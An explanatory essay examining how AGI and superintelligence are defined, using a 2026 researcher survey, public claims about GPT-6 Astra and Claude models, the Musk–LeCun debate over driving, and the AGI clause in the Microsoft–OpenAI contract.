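Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. The Romanian site Playtech reports the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. That definition excludes the driver. It probably includes the generalist and the researcher, if they can handle unfamiliar tasks.

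About 22% of the researchers said AGI already exists, while 52% said reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, the first figure would be uncertain by about eight percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. Everyone had the same definition, so some of the disagreement may come from different readings of "wide range" or "well-trained", and some from different beliefs about what current systems can do.

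The survey doesn't show what researchers mean by AGI, because Cybernews supplied the definition. The same is true of the institute's panel and of Metaculus, while AI Impacts asks about other concepts. None of the survey questions described here is about whether AGI must drive, have a body or make discoveries. Sacher and colleagues asked when AI will be able to make a great discovery, but someone can expect that by 2030 without thinking that AGI requires it.

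### Who answers and how analysts combine the answers

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the newest edition of its survey and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate can skew the results a great deal if people who reply think differently from those who don't. Suppose half of those who replied expected high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but only 30% of those who ignored the invitation did. The share among everyone invited would then be 32%.

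Survey samples could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. If staff at other companies have expectations similar to those of Anthropic's staff, including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier.

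Analysts' choices also affect the published dates. Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives only three combinations of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. The choice between median and mean can also matter. Among the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed at AGI conferences, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2073. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean upwards.

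Even a perfect survey would not show which definition of AGI is best. Most English speakers once called whales fish, but biologists had good reasons to classify them differently. AI researchers know more than most people about when a machine might drive or do science, but that doesn't give them special authority over whether a machine must do either to be called general. Researchers could at least learn how people use the term by describing the three machines and asking which are AGI, without mentioning any definition.

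## Public claims that AGI has arrived, and what depends on the word

People who announce that AGI has arrived rarely define the term, so readers have to infer a definition from the evidence offered for the claim.

### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time. He added that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that in some ways "we're into the AGI era now". He was unsure whether Astra, the model before it or the one after would count, but he expected one of them to "cross most people's AGI threshold".

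That standard makes AGI depend on opinion, so a model could become AGI without changing if enough people relaxed their definitions. Astra had apparently not met the standard among researchers by early October, when only about 22% of those who answered the Cybernews survey said AGI existed.

Brockman came closer to a definition of his own when the interviewer asked whether AGI must keep learning. He replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its neural network or by writing notes to itself. His definition includes no specific requirement for driving or research, but taken literally, it would require Astra to learn to drive for a user who needed a driver.

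He probably had computer work in mind. He described Astra's main advance as its ability to operate a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does. In April he had said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. That claim is easier to believe if AGI means doing computer work, although a text model can also be part of a driving system, as Waymo's EMMA showed.

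Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was more definite. He replied to OpenAI's announcement on X with "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the full post, which says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more are coming, but not what Astra can do. The Tribune defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people at any intellectual task. That definition would require the ability to do research, and to drive if driving counts as intellectual, but nothing in Huang's post shows that he was using it.

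It was also his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Both that article and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* suggest that he was promoting his company's chips. A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to want a definition that other people can check it against.

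### Two organizations that checked the claim

ARC Prize tested Astra and declined to call it AGI, although the model scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two set-ups. ARC Prize defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

"Any skill" includes both driving and research, but a system need not already have either. The generalist that cannot do science qualifies if it could learn research as readily as a person could, and the researcher that cannot drive qualifies if it could learn with about as much practice as a teenager needs. The driver does not qualify, because it cannot learn anything else. The definition does not specify which human sets the standard. If AGI must be able to learn whatever the most gifted person in each field can learn, no individual human would meet the definition.

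Before it launched the test, ARC Prize expected that even a model that solved the games would still need many more actions than a person. Astra instead used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. That removes one reason for doubt, at least for games of this kind.

ARC Prize's remaining reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. They have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that involve no chance, unlike roads and laboratories. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after a machine met it. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

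AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined Huang's and Brockman's claims on 10 September. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore assessed Astra against many proposed tests, including Turing's conversation test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

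The comparison treats both driving and research as relevant. AGI Society lists Waymo's safety studies and an earlier "Robot Scientist" project in automated discovery among the benchmarks for abilities outside text. Astra's results cover areas such as reasoning, computer use, software, science and professional work, and AGI Society says that other proposed dimensions have not been tested directly.

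AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI announced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalize and verify it. The same caution applies to driving and research, because Waymo's cars do one and Claude helps with the other by proving theorems. No one has publicly demonstrated a single system that does both well, and AGI is supposed to be a single system.

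### "Almost" AGI at a computer

Ethan Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November, defines AGI in One Useful Thing as an AI that can match most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. He points out that this definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many.

The driving system fails this definition. The research system passes if it matches most experts at the desk work of research. The general system that cannot do science can also pass if it does other computer tasks at an expert level, because research is a small share of what people do at computers.

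Mollick judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. From a single request, it worked out how to control a small keyboard for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to build a service for equipment sellers. He stopped the trial before the business opened, so he didn't test whether the model could run it.

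The model's weaknesses showed when Mollick asked it for a website based on a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game that involved ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not detected any of them itself.

Mollick found that in many tasks some part of the model's work fell well short of an expert's, often because it judged its own output badly. This kind of gap doesn't fit neatly into a definition that counts tasks, and he didn't find that the model failed at more than half of all computer tasks. Poor judgment of its own output also matters in research, which ends with judging the result, and it showed in Fable 5.2's overlong paper on company fees.

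Mollick says he would once have associated one of Fable 5.2's videos with AGI. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini program, said in May that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thought they could not yet learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). Both men have apparently raised their standards as the models improved. Raising them could be unfair, or the earlier standards could have been poor tests, as chess proved to be.

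Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, holds to a lower standard. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general although they did most things badly. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", because a system that learns to predict text must learn a great deal about the world. But chatbots were fluent for years before they could contribute to research, and the early ones drove badly even in simple simulations. If mastering language solved every other problem, those gaps would not have existed. His argument is stronger if it claims only that language makes other abilities easier to acquire.

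Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Astra could still count as AGI if it only does what he can do, since a machine at the human level doesn't have to exceed people. Lacking a creative spark would matter a lot for research but hardly at all for driving.

### Musk and LeCun on superintelligence

Agüera y Arcas also observes that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Both terms came up in an exchange on X on 22 November, two days after Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

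Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, had already called the proof a feat of superintelligence. On the 22nd he replied to the commentator Liv Boeree, who had joked that a question about where a function equals zero now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. Musk wrote that superintelligence had unmistakably arrived and welcomed people to the singularity, a hypothetical point when AI far surpasses human abilities and speeds up technological change. As El Cronista notes, he did not name a model or give specific evidence in the post.

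Yann LeCun replied within hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his post, which says that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours and developers have billions of hours of training data. He noted that Musk in particular has such data, presumably from Tesla's cars. He also wrote that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

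Another user objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is fair, but language models also begin with an enormous amount of training. Someone else wrote that superhuman self-driving cars already carry customers. That doesn't answer LeCun's point, because he was asking about a system that could learn to drive quickly, and robotaxis took years to develop and work only within set limits.

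His argument has three premises:

1. Most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.
2. A superintelligent system could learn anything that most 17-year-olds can learn, at least as quickly.
3. No AI system can learn to drive that quickly, because Level 5 driving still doesn't exist, despite all the data.

If these premises are true, no AI system is superintelligent. LeCun did not state the second premise in the post, but he had used it before. In 2024 he said that AI systems smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*.

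The first premise is roughly right if it refers to practice at the wheel, although many learners need more than 20 hours. The third is harder to establish, because the absence of Level 5 cars shows only that no company has finished building one. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which one of the latest general models was given a suitable car and 20 hours of lessons.

Companies also have to meet a higher standard than a 17-year-old. A car that drove anywhere as well as a new driver would crash too often to sell. Even a car that drove perfectly would need time to prove its safety. At Waymo's February pace of about four million miles a week, driving 300 million miles without a death would take 75 weeks. LeCun wrote only two days after Alpöge's announcement. The lack of a Level 5 car will be better evidence if it persists for years while companies try to use these models for driving.

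LeCun has a better argument for the third premise. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, he says that training systems to imitate human drivers has not produced general self-driving, even with millions of hours of recordings. He thinks AI lacks the understanding of the physical world that animals gain by watching and acting. It is quite likely that no current system could learn to drive in 20 hours, given how language models performed in driving and robotics tests up to 2025. But that is a judgment about how the systems learn, and the absence of a Level 5 car is only a small part of the evidence for it.

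### What an inability to drive disproves

The second premise depends on what "superintelligence" means. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) gives the usual definition as AI with intellect beyond human capability, but does not specify in how many fields. If the system must surpass people in every field, and driving counts as a field, then it must be able to drive, which most 17-year-olds can learn to do. It need not be able to drive if surpassing people in one field is enough.

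Musk's evidence is a single proof, which could at most support the second reading, and by that standard Deep Blue was already superintelligent in 1997.

The argument is even weaker when applied to AGI, which was not LeCun's target. The 8-year-old in his own example cannot drive and might not be able to learn in 20 hours, but she has the capacity to learn eventually, and nobody doubts that she has general intelligence. The table therefore separates a system that has never learned to drive from one that could not learn, even with lessons and suitable equipment.

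| Claim about the system | It has never learned to drive | It could not learn to drive |
|---|---|---|
| It is AGI, meaning that it can do every human task | Disproved | Disproved |
| It is AGI, meaning that it can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not disproved | Disproved |
| It is AGI, meaning that it matches most experts at most intellectual computer tasks (One Useful Thing) | Not disproved | Not disproved, unless the cause also spoils most computer tasks |
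| It is superintelligent in every field, including driving | Disproved, unless it could learn very quickly | Disproved |
| It is superintelligent in one other field | Not disproved | Not disproved |

In May, LeCun suggested that a system shows real intelligence by solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder. By that standard, Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts in favour of current models, even if they drive badly. LeCun could answer that the games are too simple to matter, and ARC Prize itself has given a similar caution.

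A more direct objection to Musk comes from research, the field in which he claimed success. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), published a week after Alpöge's announcement, says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A system that surpassed people in every field would also be better at choosing what to study. Because this objection is about research, Musk could not dismiss it as a complaint about missing sensors or road permits.

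### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, large sums of money depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI's public definition, in its charter, was highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits.

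Neither of these standards specifically required research, but they treat the test cases differently. Under the charter's wording, the generalist that cannot do science could have ended Microsoft's access to new technology if it outperformed people at most work, but the driving system could not have. Under the profit test, a very successful fleet of driverless cars might also have ended that access.

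OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025. OpenAI's board could no longer declare AGI alone, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Once the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

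In April 2026 the companies announced another amendment, under which OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of technical progress. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. In September, Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that AGI was "finally, I think" out of the agreement, and Brockman did not correct him. The full contract is private, so a minor clause that mentions AGI could remain.

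Under the 2019 terms, an announcement by OpenAI's president that the AGI era had begun might have looked like the first step towards cutting off the company's largest partner. The terms had changed by September 2026, so Brockman's remarks probably had no such consequence and were less risky to make.

### When the question is really about something else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discussed such cases in general terms in *Disguised Queries* (2008). He imagines a factory where workers sort blue, egg-shaped objects called "bleggs" from red cubes called "rubes". Nearly all bleggs contain vanadium, and nearly all rubes contain palladium. A worker finds a blue egg with palladium inside and asks whether it is really a blegg. If the factory sorts objects to extract the metals, the useful question is which metal this one contains. The worker already knows that, so there is nothing left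 to discover by asking whether it is "really" a blegg.

The question "Is it AGI?" can stand in for more specific questions. An employer may want to know whether a system can keep accounts, and a government may want to know whether it could accelerate weapons research. Under Microsoft's 2019 contract with OpenAI, a lawyer would have wanted to know whether Microsoft's licence still applied. Once they have their answers, calling the system AGI adds no information. The answers can also differ for the same system. For example, a system that drives cars could threaten millions of jobs without being able to improve its own software.

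For example, Giella's article reports that on the day of LeCun's post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could hardly stay in control of AI that improved itself without limits. That danger depends on whether AI can do AI research, and it would be just as great if the system could not drive a car. LeCun's reply to Musk therefore doesn't address Wang's warning.

In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky recommends stating a disagreement without the disputed word. In his example, two people argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. When they stop using the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate, the other says that nobody has an auditory experience, and they find that they agree on both points.

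In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is merely verbal. The two sides stop using the key term and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is not merely verbal, and if they cannot, it probably is. Chalmers makes an exception for concepts so basic that no other words can express them.

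This test resolves much of the dispute between Musk and LeCun. Musk could say that AI helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, LeCun could say that no AI can drive everywhere a person can, and both could be right.

But the wider argument over language models contains a real disagreement. Brockman thinks text models will lead to AGI. LeCun said in 2024 that they are "a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence. Even without the disputed terms, the two could still disagree about whether improving today's language models will produce a machine that learns to drive from a few dozen hours of practice, a question that experiments could settle.

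Yudkowsky's view also applies most clearly when people already know what a system can do. AGI Society's comparison shows that people don't fully know what Astra can do, so those who argue over whether it is AGI may partly be making different guesses about the results of tests that nobody has run.

### Why a shared definition still matters

Whether a system is called AGI can have consequences even when nothing about the system is in doubt. Chalmers accepts that a verbal dispute can matter in practice when people attach laws or attitudes to a word. Giella mentions a US bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A court could apply such a law only if it had a definition of superintelligence. If the definition required a system to surpass people in just one field, the ban would cover chess programs. If it required a system to surpass them in every field, a company might avoid the ban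 by pointing out that its system could not drive.

Legislators can sometimes avoid the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill that Giella describes, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems in an emergency, whether or not those systems are AGI.

Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy, which people keep disputing because the words express approval as well as describe. If "intelligence" is partly like this, better evidence about machines will not end the argument. But people can still agree on a definition for a particular purpose, such as a law or contract, even if it doesn't capture the word's true meaning. The law, for example, sets an age of adulthood without determining when childhood really ends.

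Aguilera Briones is more concerned with who chooses the definition. He compares an AGI standard written by a company that would profit from meeting it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard might be sound, but the public has reason to want an outside check. The expert panel in the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would have provided one, although the companies' private interests also shaped the terms.

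Forecasts also need a fixed meaning. If half of a group expects a machine that passes Mollick's test and the other half expects one that can learn any human skill, the average of their dates is not a forecast for either machine. A list of every relevant ability would avoid the confusion, but nobody can write one, and a general word is useful partly because it lets people predict abilities they have not tested. For example, a person who drives well can probably learn to work a cash register. "AGI" would be more useful if machines' abilities were as closely correlated, but so far a model's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it would drive.

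Definitions also influence what researchers try to build. A laboratory that adopts Mollick's definition has little reason to spend money on cars or robots, while one that adopts ARC Prize's has to care how quickly its system could learn to drive, even if it never intends to sell a car. LeCun's work on new kinds of AI makes sense if physical understanding is essential to intelligence, as does OpenAI's focus on text models if the goal is computer work.
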